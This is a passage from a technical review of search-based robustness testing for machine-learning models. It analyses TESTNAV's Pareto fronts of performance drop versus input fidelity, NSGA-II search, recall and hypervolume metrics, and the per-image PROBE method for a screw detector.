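where λ says how much a unit of degradation counts relative to a unit of fidelity. In the example, O has the highest sum if λ is below 1.25, G if it is between 1.25 and about 3.57, and H if it is higher. A, C, D and F never come first, although no other configuration dominates them.

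A weighted sum can select only configurations on the outer edge of a plot of δ against ρ, where a taut string around the points would touch. D lies just inside that edge. At D's fidelity of 0.85, the straight line from O to G passes through δ = 0.12, and D has only 0.11. Ciaccia and Martinenghi, in *Reconciling Skyline and Ranking Queries*, describe the same problem with a used car that is undominated on price and mileage but isn't the best buy under any choice of weights.

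*Global dynamic optimization approach to predict activation in metabolic pathways* uses the ε-constraint method instead of weighted sums, because weighted sums can't recover the parts of a front that curve inwards.

TESTNAV's comparison methods use a different combined score,

s(θ) = min(δ(θ), ρ(θ)),

which is high only if both degradation and fidelity are high. With the raw values in the example, every configuration has a lower δ than ρ, so s is always equal to δ. The highest value belongs to H, the most damaged configuration, and fidelity has no influence on the choice. Dividing δ by its maximum of 0.31 changes the result. G then scores 0.70 and H only 0.45.

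| Combined score | Highest with raw values | Highest with δ divided by 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ + δ | O | G |
| min(ρ, δ) | H | G |

The front is the same in both columns. Arif and colleagues normalise δ and ρ before combining them so that neither is much smaller than the other throughout, but the choice can then depend on configurations that nobody would select. Suppose the tester adds a tenth configuration that ruins the images, with ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.80. Dividing δ by this new maximum gives G a score of 0.30 and H a score of 0.39, so H now beats G although neither configuration has changed.

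Chomicki and colleagues prove that, for any configuration on a front without exact duplicates, there is some combined score that ranks it first. Their proof uses a weighted version of the smaller-of-two score. For D, it is

min(ρ / 0.85, δ / 0.11).

D scores 1. Every other configuration has a lower ρ or a lower δ than D and so scores less than 1, with F closest at 0.87. But the weights come from D's scores, so a tester would have to know D already or try many weights. Arif and colleagues avoid choosing weights by using NSGA-II, a search algorithm that ranks configurations by dominance.

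Combined scores still make sense for a tester who knows roughly how to trade degradation against fidelity. Ciaccia and Martinenghi propose a compromise for this case, called a restricted skyline. The user gives a range of acceptable weights, and the method drops any configuration that another one matches or beats at every weight in the range. If the tester decides that a unit of degradation counts one to two times as much as a unit of fidelity, so that λ lies between 1 and 2, the example's front shrinks from seven configurations to three.

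| Configuration | ρ + δ | ρ + 2δ | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| A | 0.97 | 0.99 | no, O is higher throughout |
| C | 0.94 | 1.00 | no, O is at least as high throughout |
| D | 0.96 | 1.07 | yes |
| F | 0.86 | 0.98 | no, O is higher throughout |
| G | 0.94 | 1.18 | yes |
| H | 0.76 | 1.07 | no, G is higher throughout |

Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because each sum is linear in λ. D survives even though no single value of λ puts it first. A front of 27 configurations may be too long to inspect by hand, and using a range of λ shortens it more transparently than using a single set of weights. The range still depends on the units of the scores, so the tester has to choose it after deciding how to scale them.

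### The unperturbed configuration

O applies no perturbation, so it has the highest possible fidelity and a δ of 0 for every model. Its place on the front therefore gives no information about the classifier. Another configuration can dominate O only by matching its fidelity while reducing the model's performance.

This could happen on TESTNAV's code benchmarks if chrF ignored whitespace there. Any whitespace or newline configuration that caused a net increase of at least one failed problem would then dominate O. A tie is very unlikely under SSIM because all four image perturbations change the pixels.

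Arif and colleagues define the front over all of Θ, which includes O. But their counts of configurations with one, two, three and four active perturbations already add up to the full size of each front. For SSIM, the counts are 9, 12, 4 and 2, which total 27 without O. They do not say how they treated O. They most likely left it out, since a tie could explain its absence from some of the eight fronts but hardly from the SSIM one. This probably has little effect on their results, because it concerns one configuration per front, and any search can include O with no extra effort.

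In *Butterfly Effect Attack*, Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) search for small changes to one part of a driving scene that cause an object detector to make mistakes in another part. They start with 100 random changes and deliberately add a "zero mask", which leaves the image as it is. One of their three objectives is to keep the change small, and only the zero mask has a size of zero, so nothing can dominate it. The plots show the best result for each objective separately, so if the zero mask survives the search, the best result for size is the original photograph.

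Leaving O out also changes which configurations can come first under a weighted sum. In the example, A and D join G and H, although D comes first only if λ is between about 1.11 and 1.15. The rest of the front stays the same.

A tester who wants to leave O out should find the front first and remove O afterwards. Suppose a slight brightness change has a fidelity of 0.97 and doesn't reduce accuracy. O dominates it, so it is not on the front. If the tester removes O before the calculation, nothing else dominates the change, and it appears on the front as a candidate weakness even though it is harmless. The same would happen with a change that slightly improves accuracy, because its δ is also 0.

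## Searching for the front when not everything can be tested

With TESTNAV's four perturbation types, a tester can measure all 1,296 configurations, but ten types with six levels each would give about 60 million. A tester could run only a small share of those and would have to use the results so far to choose which to run next.

TESTNAV makes this choice with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines and randomly alters them to produce new ones, and keeps the best. NSGA-II ranks candidates by dominance, so it doesn't need a combined score.

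### How TESTNAV uses NSGA-II

With the settings that Arif and colleagues selected, the search works as follows:

1. Draw 110 different configurations at random and measure δ and ρ for each.
2. Combine and alter members of this population to propose up to 110 new configurations.
3. Measure the proposals that are new, and look up the stored scores of any that the search has tried before.
4. Pool the old population with the proposals, rank the pool by dominance, and keep the best 110.
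5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has made 6,480 proposals.

The budget of 6,480 is five times the number of configurations, so the search has to repeat some. Repeats count toward the budget but don't require running the model again. Arif and colleagues set the budget this high to watch the search converge, and they measure efficiency by the number of different configurations tested.

Step 2 begins with crossover, which takes two parent configurations and, for each perturbation type, creates two new levels at equal distances on either side of the parents' average. The crossover index η_c controls the spread. For example, if the parents have blur levels 1 and 3 and η_c = 1, a random draw that gives a fairly wide spread produces −0.24 and 4.24, which TESTNAV rounds to the nearest valid levels, 0 and 4. With η_c = 15, the same draw produces 0.89 and 3.11, which round back to 1 and 3. In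 the standard form of this crossover, about a third of draws change these two levels when η_c = 1, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when η_c = 15. On a grid of whole numbers, crossover with a high index therefore does little except reshuffle the parents' existing levels.

Mutation then changes some levels at random. A lower mutation index η_m produces larger steps. With the selected value of 5, about half of mutations in the middle of the range move the level by at least one after rounding, compared with about a fifth with a value of 15.

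The ranking in step 4 is called non-dominated sorting. Configurations that no other configuration in the pool dominates get rank 1. The algorithm sets these aside, gives rank 2 to those that are now undominated, and repeats the process. In the earlier example of nine blur and noise configurations, O, A, C, D, F, G and H have rank 1, and B and E have rank 2.

NSGA-II fills the new population rank by rank. If a whole rank doesn't fit, it keeps the configurations in less crowded parts of the plot of δ against ρ. For each score, it takes the gap between a configuration's two neighbours and divides it by the full range within that rank. The sum of the two results is the crowding distance. It gives the configurations at the ends an infinite distance, so they come first.

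| Configuration | Gap in ρ ÷ range | Gap in δ ÷ range | Crowding distance | Kept if there is room for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | end | end | infinite | yes |
| A | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.41 | no |
| C | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.47 | yes |
| D | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.45 | no |
| F | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.69 | yes |
| G | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1.14 | yes |
| H | end | end | infinite | yes |

A and D drop out although both are on the true front. TESTNAV still returns them at the end, because it records every configuration it has measured and outputs the full list, sorted by rank and crowding distance. However, they can no longer serve as parents unless the search generates them again.

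A larger population loses fewer members in this way. *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (Zheng and Doerr, 2021) proves that, on two artificial problems with two objectives each, a population at least four times the size of the front never loses a point of the front once it has found it. In the paper's experiments, a population only as large as the front missed about 20% of it on one problem and 40% on the other. *From Understanding the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-II* (2022) adds that population size matters much more for NSGA-II than for many algorithms with a single objective. TESTNAV's population of 110 is just over four times the 27 members of the two Tiny-ImageNet fronts, and slightly under four times the 30 members of the largest front.

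### Tuning on the test problems

Arif and colleagues chose the settings by trying four values each for η_c, η_m and the population size. They ran all 64 combinations on all eight fronts with ten random seeds, a total of 5,120 runs. The winning combination, η_c = 1, η_m = 5 and a population of 110, reached at least 99.9% of the front in the most cases, with worst-case performance as the tie-breaker. The values for η_c and population size are at the edge of the tested range, so even wider crossover or a larger population might have done better.

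The settings were tuned and evaluated on the same eight fronts, so the results probably overstate how well they would work on a new benchmark. Testers with a new benchmark also couldn't repeat the tuning, because it requires knowing the exact front. One competitor, a genetic algorithm with a single combined score, uses the settings selected for TESTNAV and might have done better with its own. This advantage for TESTNAV may be limited, because the selection rewarded runs that found the whole front by the end of the budget, however long they took, while the main comparison measures speed.

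### Front recall and the random baseline

Front recall is the share of the exact front that a search has found so far. If E_u is the set of the first u different configurations tested, then

recall(u) = |E_u ∩ P*| / |P*|.

A search that has found 20 members of a 27-member front has a recall of 0.74. To summarise a whole run, Arif and colleagues plot recall against u and take the area under the curve:

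area = (1/N) × the sum of (rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁)/2 for i = 1 to N − 1,

where rᵢ is the recall after i configurations and N = 1,296. The area is close to the average recall over all possible stopping points. An area of 0.70 means that a tester who stopped at a random point would, on average, have found 70% of the front.

Testing the configurations in random order gives a baseline. Each member of the front is equally likely to appear at any position in the order, so the expected recall after u configurations is u/N. Putting this into the formula gives an expected area of (N² − 1)/(2N²), or just under 0.5.

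Testing in random order is expected to go through most of the configurations before it finds the last member of the front. The k members of the front divide the other N − k configurations into k + 1 gaps, including those before the first member and after the last, and all the gaps have the same expected length. For a front of 27 among 1,296 configurations, that length is 1,269/28, or about 45. Random testing is therefore expected to complete the front with about 45 configurations left, after testing about 1,251.

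Arif and colleagues measured areas between 0.490 and 0.526 for random search, averaged over ten runs. Chance alone would produce this much variation, because the average of ten random runs on fronts of these sizes has a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Differences of that size between the other methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### TESTNAV compared with simpler searches

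Besides random search, Arif and colleagues tested two methods that maximise a single score, the smaller of δ and ρ. Greedy search starts from a random configuration and repeatedly moves to the best neighbour, where neighbours differ by one level in one perturbation. When no neighbour improves the score, it restarts elsewhere. The scalar genetic algorithm works like TESTNAV but selects by this score. The table gives the area under the recall curve.

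| Benchmark | Fidelity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Scalar genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP | chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| QQP | BERTScore | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval | chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval | BERTScore | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
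| MBPP | chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP | BERTScore | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV has the largest area on only three of the eight fronts. Greedy search has the largest on three and the scalar genetic algorithm on two. TESTNAV's lead is clear on the two Tiny-ImageNet fronts, but it is only 0.016 on MBPP with chrF. TESTNAV's main advantage is consistency, since its area never falls below 0.646, whereas greedy search does worse than random order on Tiny-ImageNet with KID.

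Arif and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shape of the fronts and argue that TESTNAV helps when a front is broad. But the number of members in a front doesn't predict which method wins. Greedy search wins by 0.061 on the largest of the eight fronts, MBPP with BERTScore, which has 30 members. Greedy search may do well where many members of the front are neighbours in the grid of severity levels, because it tests all the neighbours of each good configuration it finds.

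TESTNAV looks better if the tester wants the complete front. It had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations, or about 464 to 1,157, and finished up to 2.15 times earlier than the baselines that also found every member. Needing 89.3% is not much better than testing in random order. Some runs also missed a few members. On Tiny-ImageNet, Arif and colleagues report a final recall of 0.993, which corresponds to two missed members out of 270 over ten runs.

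These completion figures also depend on hindsight, because Arif and colleagues could tell when a search had found the whole front only after testing all 1,296 configurations. A tester without the exact front would have to keep searching for some time after the last discovery before concluding that nothing was left to find. It is also unclear how the percentages would change in a larger space. Even if the 35.8% figure held for ten perturbation types, it would mean testing more than 21 million configurations.

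### Testing the simplest combinations first

The published make-up of the fronts is enough to calculate how well another simple method would have done. The tester starts with the clean set, then tests all configurations with one active perturbation, then all those with two, and so on, in random order within each group. This requires no search algorithm or settings.

On Tiny-ImageNet with SSIM, 21 of the 27 members have one or two active perturbations. The tester would therefore find 78% of the front within the first 171 configurations. The same calculation for all eight fronts gives these expected areas:

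| Front | Best method tested | Its area | Simplest combinations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | TESTNAV | 0.704 | 0.860 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | TESTNAV | 0.686 | 0.755 |
| QQP, chrF | scalar genetic | 0.693 | 0.792 |
| QQP, BERTScore | greedy | 0.782 | 0.802 |
| HumanEval, chrF | scalar genetic | 0.753 | 0.679 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | greedy | 0.783 | 0.864 |
| MBPP, chrF | TESTNAV | 0.697 | 0.650 |
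| MBPP, BERTScore | greedy | 0.751 | 0.762 |

Testing the simplest combinations first gives a larger area than every method in the study on six of the eight fronts, although the margins on QQP and MBPP with BERTScore are small. It does worse on the two code fronts that use chrF. These fronts contain many configurations with three or four active perturbations, possibly because chrF ignores whitespace by default.

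This weakens the case for TESTNAV. Arif and colleagues are right that fidelity doesn't fall steadily as the number of perturbations rises, and they argue that this makes testing in a fixed order ineffective. But most of these fronts still have enough simple members for the fixed order to find them early. The fixed order is much less suitable for completing a front. On seven of the eight, it would find the last member only after about 1,090 to 1,210 configurations on average. A sensible compromise would be to test all 170 configurations with one or two active perturbations first, then use them as NSGA-II's starting population in place of 110 random ones.

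### Searching on one score only

Arif and colleagues also ran TESTNAV's genetic algorithm with one of its two objectives removed. Searching only for high degradation gave areas between 0.185 and 0.384, well below the 0.5 for random order. Searching only for high fidelity gave areas between 0.612 and 0.771. The highest of these exceeds TESTNAV's best area of 0.730, so on at least one front the search did better without any information about the model's failures.

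This is probably because most members of the front are close to the clean inputs. A search for fidelity starts with mild configurations and works outwards, while a search for degradation uses its tests on severe ones, few of which are on the front. The success of testing simple combinations first also supports this explanation.

Arif and colleagues conclude that both objectives are necessary, and note that the single-objective runs varied more between seeds. The evidence that the degradation objective is necessary is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the fidelity-only search was never more than 0.085 worse than TESTNAV.

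The result also shows a weakness of front recall, which counts every member equally. In the nine-configuration example, missing either A or G lowers recall by one seventh. But A causes a drop of only 0.02, whereas without G the worst drop at a fidelity of 0.70 would appear to be 0.12 instead of 0.24. A search can therefore score well by finding mild configurations that hardly affect the model. If the worst-drop curve is the main interest, it is better to compare the curve from the search with the exact one at several fidelity thresholds.

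### Signals from inside the network

Software testers have developed other signals for finding useful test inputs, several of them based on the neural network's internal activity. Arif and colleagues tried seven of these signals on Tiny-ImageNet, using each as the only search objective. Four measure coverage, or how much of the network's range of internal activity the tests trigger. DeepGini measures how uncertain the network's predictions are. LSA and DSA measure how unusual an input is compared with the training data.

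The best of these signals was k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), which divides each neuron's normal range of values into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. With SSIM as the fidelity measure, its final recall was 0.900, compared with 0.993 for TESTNAV. The weakest signals were top-k neuron coverage, at 0.496, and LSA, at 0.581. With KID, KMNC tied with TESTNAV at 0.993.

High final recall is easy to reach here because the budget allows five proposals per configuration. Any search that kept proposing new configurations would eventually find the whole front, even if its signal were unrelated to δ or ρ. KMNC's tie may therefore mean only that its search reached nearly every configuration, and the low scores of other signals may mean that their searches got stuck. The area under the recall curve would be more informative.

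### Earlier searches without a fidelity score

Before TESTNAV, *HOMRS* (Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh, 2021) used NSGA-II to select small sets of chains of up to three image transformations, such as rotation, blur and a change of contrast. Like TESTNAV, it applied each chain to a whole dataset. On handwritten digits, at least one chain in the selected set changed the model's prediction for 76% of images, compared with 21% for randomly chosen sets.

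Tambon and colleagues reject a set of transformed images if the model becomes too unsure of its answers, rather than scoring how closely the images resemble their originals. The limit lies between the model's certainty on normal images and its certainty on noise. This prevents the search from trading fidelity against failures, but the check depends on the model under test, so ruined images would pass if the model were confidently wrong about them.

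In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) generate new road and Mars scenes in a simulator, so there is no original photograph to compare them with. They search for scenes that reduce accuracy and differ from one another, and use an image-generating network to make the simulated scenes look realistic.

### PROBE: a separate front for each image

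A TESTNAV configuration applies the same settings to every image. *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, May 2026) presents PROBE, which instead searches for a separate front for each image. The team developed it with the Danish Technological Institute, whose robots take apart used laptops. The robots rely on an object detector to find screws, and a mistake can leave a job unfinished or damage the laptop.

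PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one for its radius (8 to 80 pixels), one for how gradually it fades, and three for the change in red, green and blue. Each colour can change by at most 48 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the centre of the patch must be on or close to a labelled object. NSGA-II then tries to minimise three scores:

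- the detector's average confidence in its correct detections;
- the average overlap between the detected and the true position of each object;
- the size of the perturbation, calculated as the share of pixels affected times the relative strength of the colour change.

The first two correspond to degradation, and the third, size, is only a rough substitute for fidelity. A patch that affects 2% of the pixels at half the maximum strength scores 0.01, whether it covers a screw completely or lies mostly on the bare metal next to it.

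The population has 40 members and evolves for 500 generations, so each run takes 20,000 evaluations. Isaku and colleagues ran the search ten times on each of 827 images, for a total of about 165 million evaluations, compared with about 13 million for TESTNAV's exhaustive pass over Tiny-ImageNet. Searching image by image takes many evaluations, but it reveals damage to difficult images that would be obscured if the results were averaged with those for easy ones.

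PROBE's settings vary continuously, so there is no exact front against which to calculate recall. Isaku and colleagues therefore compare PROBE with random search on 802 of the images, giving both the same number of evaluations. Hypervolume measures how much of the score space a set of solutions dominates. The failure rate is the share of the returned perturbations that make the detector miss, mislabel or misplace an object, or give conflicting answers. The last column gives the average size of the perturbations that caused a failure.

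| Detector | Method | Hypervolume | Failure rate | Size of failing perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| origSCDM | PROBE | 0.1474 | 26.3% | 0.0112 |
| origSCDM | random | 0.0935 | 9.9% | 0.0152 |
| noscrewSCDM | PROBE | 0.1119 | 23.3% | 0.0135 |
| noscrewSCDM | random | 0.0559 | 6.4% | 0.0218 |
| fixtureSCDM | PROBE | 0.0249 | 10.4% | 0.0039 |
| fixtureSCDM | random | 0.0197 | 1.5% | 0.0152 |

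PROBE found failures 2.7 to 6.9 times as often as random search, with smaller perturbations, and all the differences were statistically significant. But random search is a weak baseline, and Isaku and colleagues didn't test a greedy or single-score search, the kind that beat TESTNAV on several fronts.

The detectors origSCDM and noscrewSCDM mostly gave objects the wrong label, while fixtureSCDM more often put them in the wrong place. Isaku and colleagues also checked perturbations that caused no failure, counting a change of more than 0.05 in confidence or overlap as a sign of instability. Confidence changed by that much in 17.8% of these cases for origSCDM, 9.8% for noscrewSCDM and about 1% for fixtureSCDM.

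These figures don't allow a clean comparison between detectors, because each was tested on images from its own training data, and fixtureSCDM had only 71. Isaku and colleagues used the remaining 25 images, which were new to all three detectors, to test whether perturbations found on one detector also work on another. The table shows the failure rates for PROBE, with those for random search in brackets.

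| Perturbations found on | Tested on origSCDM | Tested on noscrewSCDM | Tested on fixtureSCDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| origSCDM | 42.9% (24.3%) | 16.6% (6.9%) | 0.8% (0.1%) |
| noscrewSCDM | 29.8% (16.0%) | 37.3% (11.8%) | 2.4% (0.2%) |
| fixtureSCDM | 18.4% (13.2%) | 8.3% (4.4%) | 15.2% (0.7%) |

Perturbations from fixtureSCDM caused failures in origSCDM 18.4% of the time, but those from origSCDM almost never caused failures in fixtureSCDM. A tester who only reused the perturbations from origSCDM would conclude that fixtureSCDM was nearly immune, although a search on fixtureSCDM produced a failure rate of 15.2%. Isaku and colleagues recommend starting with old perturbations when testing a new version of a detector, but caution that passing them doesn't establish robustness.

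PROBE's third objective may also make the search miss more of the front. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) shows that on an artificial problem with many objectives, NSGA-II misses a constant fraction of the front for a very long time. Zheng and Doerr report difficulties with three or more objectives. PROBE may be less affected, because its first two objectives tend to fall together. For example, if the detector no longer finds a screw, its confidence and overlap for that screw are both zero.

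## Describing a front by its size, make-up and area

The simplest summary of a Pareto front is the number of configurations in it. The table shows this number for each of TESTNAV's eight exact fronts and divides the configurations by perturbation order.

| Benchmark | Fidelity measure | Members | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | SSIM | 27 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
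| Tiny-ImageNet | KID | 27 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| QQP | chrF | 13 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| QQP | BERTScore | 12 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| HumanEval | chrF | 20 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| HumanEval | BERTScore | 17 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| MBPP | chrF | 24 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| MBPP | BERTScore | 30 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 |

### Why size does not measure weakness

A larger front doesn't mean a weaker model. Suppose one classifier loses exactly half as much accuracy as another under every configuration. Halving every δ doesn't change how the configurations rank by δ, so the two fronts contain the same configurations, even though the first classifier is more robust.

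The size of the front depends on how δ and ρ vary together. If every loss of fidelity brings a larger drop in performance, all 1,296 configurations are on the front. If the configuration with the highest fidelity also causes the largest drop, it is the only one on the front.

Between these extremes is the case where the two scores are unrelated. Sort the configurations from highest to lowest fidelity, as before. The i-th configuration is on the front only if it has the highest δ of the first i. If δ is independent of ρ and there are no ties, each of those i configurations is equally likely to have the highest δ, so the chance is 1/i. Adding up these chances gives the expected size of the front:

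Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 1,296 this is about 7.7, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. *Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (Díaz and Golin, 2018) gives the same formula for any two independent scores. The formula also follows from a recurrence in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021).

All eight TESTNAV fronts are larger than 7.7. This is unsurprising because harsher perturbations tend to lower both fidelity and performance, which puts the two scores in conflict. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports that the front grew with the degree of conflict in experiments on artificial optimisation problems.

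The front's expected size also depends on the shape of the cloud of scores. Díaz and Golin report that for n points spread evenly over a disc, it grows with √n, much faster than Hₙ. A triangle gives similar growth. For example, if the largest possible drop rose linearly as fidelity fell, and the 1,296 pairs of scores were spread evenly below that line, the front would have about 63 members on average.

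A finer severity scale can therefore enlarge the front even if the model stays the same. With eleven levels per perturbation type instead of six, there would be 14,641 configurations. The front's expected size would rise from 7.7 to 10.2 for independent scores, and from 63 to about 213 for the triangle.

Adding a third score also tends to enlarge the front, because a configuration must then do at least as well as another on one more score to dominate it. With three independent scores, 1,296 configurations would give about 31 members on average. Ilienko and Jin (2026) study what happens as the number of scores grows in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. Their formula implies that with 21 independent scores, fewer than one of the 1,296 configurations would be dominated on average.

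If a tester uses SSIM and KID together, any member of either two-score front is also on the front for all three scores, barring exact ties. The two Tiny-ImageNet fronts share at most 17 members, so the three-score front would have at least 37.

### The ceiling set by the test set

A small test set limits the size of the front. The ceiling is 39 distinct pairs of scores on HumanEval, and the same calculation gives about 312 on MBPP, 913 on QQP and 8,671 on Tiny-ImageNet.

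Only the HumanEval fronts come close to their maximum possible size. The chrF front has 20 members within a range of at most 38 problems, so neighbouring members differ by at most two problems on average. But the maximum doesn't explain the differences in size between benchmarks, since the QQP fronts are smaller than the HumanEval ones despite having a much higher maximum.

Coarse scores can also make the front larger through exact ties. Jacobovic and Zuk describe an extreme case in which each score has only two possible values. If both values are equally likely, about a quarter of all configurations share the best pair of scores, which would put about 324 of 1,296 configurations on the front. A stricter definition that also excludes ties would almost certainly leave the front empty.

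*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (Li, Chen and Yao, 2020) lists front size among the measures unreliable for comparing sets of solutions, partly because duplicates inflate it. The paper examines 95 studies that used search algorithms on software problems with several objectives. To compare searches, it recommends pooling all the results and calculating the share of the pooled front that each search found. If the pool contains the exact front, this share is essentially the front recall that TESTNAV uses.

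### Which configurations reach the front

Across TESTNAV's eight fronts, 140 of the 170 members combine two or more types of perturbation. Arif and colleagues take these members as evidence that testing perturbations one at a time is not enough, and the counts support this. Single-perturbation tests would miss two thirds of the Tiny-ImageNet front with SSIM and 23 of the 24 members of the MBPP front with chrF.

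There are far more combinations than single perturbations, so these counts alone don't show that a combination is more likely to be on the front. The next table divides each count by the number of configurations available at that order (20, 150, 500 and 625).

| Front | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | 45% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | 20% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
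| QQP, chrF | 10% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| QQP, BERTScore | 10% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| HumanEval, chrF | 10% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 15% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| MBPP, chrF | 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| MBPP, BERTScore | 35% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All eight | 18.8% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Single perturbations have the highest membership rate on every front. With SSIM, nearly half of them are on the front, compared with 2 of the 625 fourfold combinations. Counts alone can be misleading, most clearly with KID, where the front has 14 threefold combinations and only 4 single perturbations. A single perturbation is still about seven times as likely to be on that front as a threefold combination.

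The counts show how much of the front a tester would lose by leaving out an order. A randomly chosen test is most likely to find a member of the front at the order with the highest rate, which is why testing the simplest combinations first did so well.

Many single perturbations may be on the front because they barely change the input, which makes them hard to dominate even if they cause only a small drop in performance. A high rate for single perturbations therefore doesn't mean that they do the most harm. To find out why they are on the front, a tester would have to list δ alongside order.

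### Severity levels and overlap

Perturbation order also ignores severity. Arif and colleagues illustrate their notation with the configurations (0, 5, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 1, 1), which have orders 1 and 4. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, both apply glass blur at its highest level, and the second adds only the mildest level of the other three perturbations.

It would be more informative to count how often each severity level of each perturbation type occurs on the front. The earlier example of nine blur and noise configurations has six front members besides the unperturbed O:

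| Type | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | none | A, D, G | C | F, H |
| Noise | A, C, F | D | G, H | not tested |

The two members with the largest drops, G and H, are the only ones with noise at level 2. Blur alone never causes a drop of more than 0.12, even at level 3, though a tester might take it for the main problem because all six members use it. A tester could use this table to decide which images to inspect, whereas the orders alone (three members of order 1 and three of order 2) would be little help.

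A tester who uses two fidelity measures can also usefully report how much the two fronts overlap, for example by dividing the number of shared members by the number on at least one front. The published counts by order give an upper limit on this ratio for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Members of the two fronts | Most they can share | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 27 and 27 | 17 | 46% |
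| QQP | 13 and 12 | 12 | 92% |
| HumanEval | 20 and 17 | 10 | 37% |
| MBPP | 24 and 30 | 16 | 42% |

The two fidelity measures must therefore disagree about most of the front's members on three of the four benchmarks. On QQP, the two fronts have similar numbers of configurations, but they could share almost all of them or none.

### Hypervolume

Two fronts with the same members can still differ greatly in how far performance falls. Hypervolume accounts for the size of the drops. The survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines it as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two scores and a reference point at fidelity τ₀ and zero degradation, hypervolume is the area under the worst-drop curve g from τ₀ to 1.

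In the nine-configuration example, the curve is a staircase, so the area is a sum of rectangles. With the reference point at (0, 0), it is

0.45 × 0.31 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.04 × 0.12 + 0.11 × 0.11 + 0.03 × 0.06 + 0.07 × 0.02 ≈ 0.220.

Each rectangle's width is a range of fidelity, and its height is the largest drop that the tester measured at that fidelity or higher.

Hypervolume avoids a problem with simpler summaries such as the average δ of the members. If a search finds another member of the front with a small drop, the average can fall even though the tester now knows more. Li and colleagues give an example in which one set has the better average on both objectives, although every solution in it is dominated by a solution in the other set. A set that is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere has the higher hypervolume, as long as the difference lies within the region that the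 reference point allows.

Hypervolume also depends on where the front's members are. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), a paper on ranking written evidence by three scores, uses it because ten claims with similar scores can be less informative than five that are spread out. But its formula measures from each claim up to the best possible scores instead of down to a reference point, so a single claim with zero on all three scores would get the maximum value of 1. Using the formula in a robustness test would require reversing the limits.

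### Choosing the fidelity range

The value of 0.220 describes the example poorly. The first rectangle, which covers fidelities from 0 to 0.45, contributes 0.140, or nearly two thirds of the total. The tester measured no configuration with a fidelity below 0.45, and the rectangle is included only because H, at 0.45, also satisfies every lower threshold.

Harsher tests can make this worse. If the tester adds a configuration with a fidelity of 0.44 and a drop of 0.60, the area rises from 0.220 to 0.347, although nothing has changed for inputs closer to the originals.

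The solution is to set the lowest acceptable fidelity before calculating the area. Li and colleagues similarly recommend, for software testing in general, removing solutions that nobody would want before scoring the rest. In one of their examples, one set of test suites scores better than another on eight common measures. A developer who insists on full code coverage would still prefer the other set, because it achieves full coverage at a cost of 450 instead of 500.

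To compute hypervolume above a minimum fidelity, the tester has to remove the configurations below the minimum and also move the reference point up to it. If the minimum is 0.70, for example, H drops out. But if the reference point stays at (0, 0), the area is 0.188, and about 89% of this lies below 0.70, because G now fills the space that H filled before.

Dividing the area by the width of the fidelity range gives the average height of the worst-drop curve over that range, which is easier to interpret than the area.

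| Lowest acceptable fidelity | Area | Average worst drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| 0.45 | 0.080 | 0.146 |
| 0.60 | 0.044 | 0.110 |
| 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.067 |
| 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.044 |

For inputs with a fidelity of at least 0.70, the worst measured drop averages 6.7 percentage points. This figure is much more meaningful than 0.220, but it still depends on the limit. G has the largest drop of any acceptable configuration, 0.24, but adds no area because it lies exactly on the limit of 0.70. I'd therefore report g at the limit together with the average.

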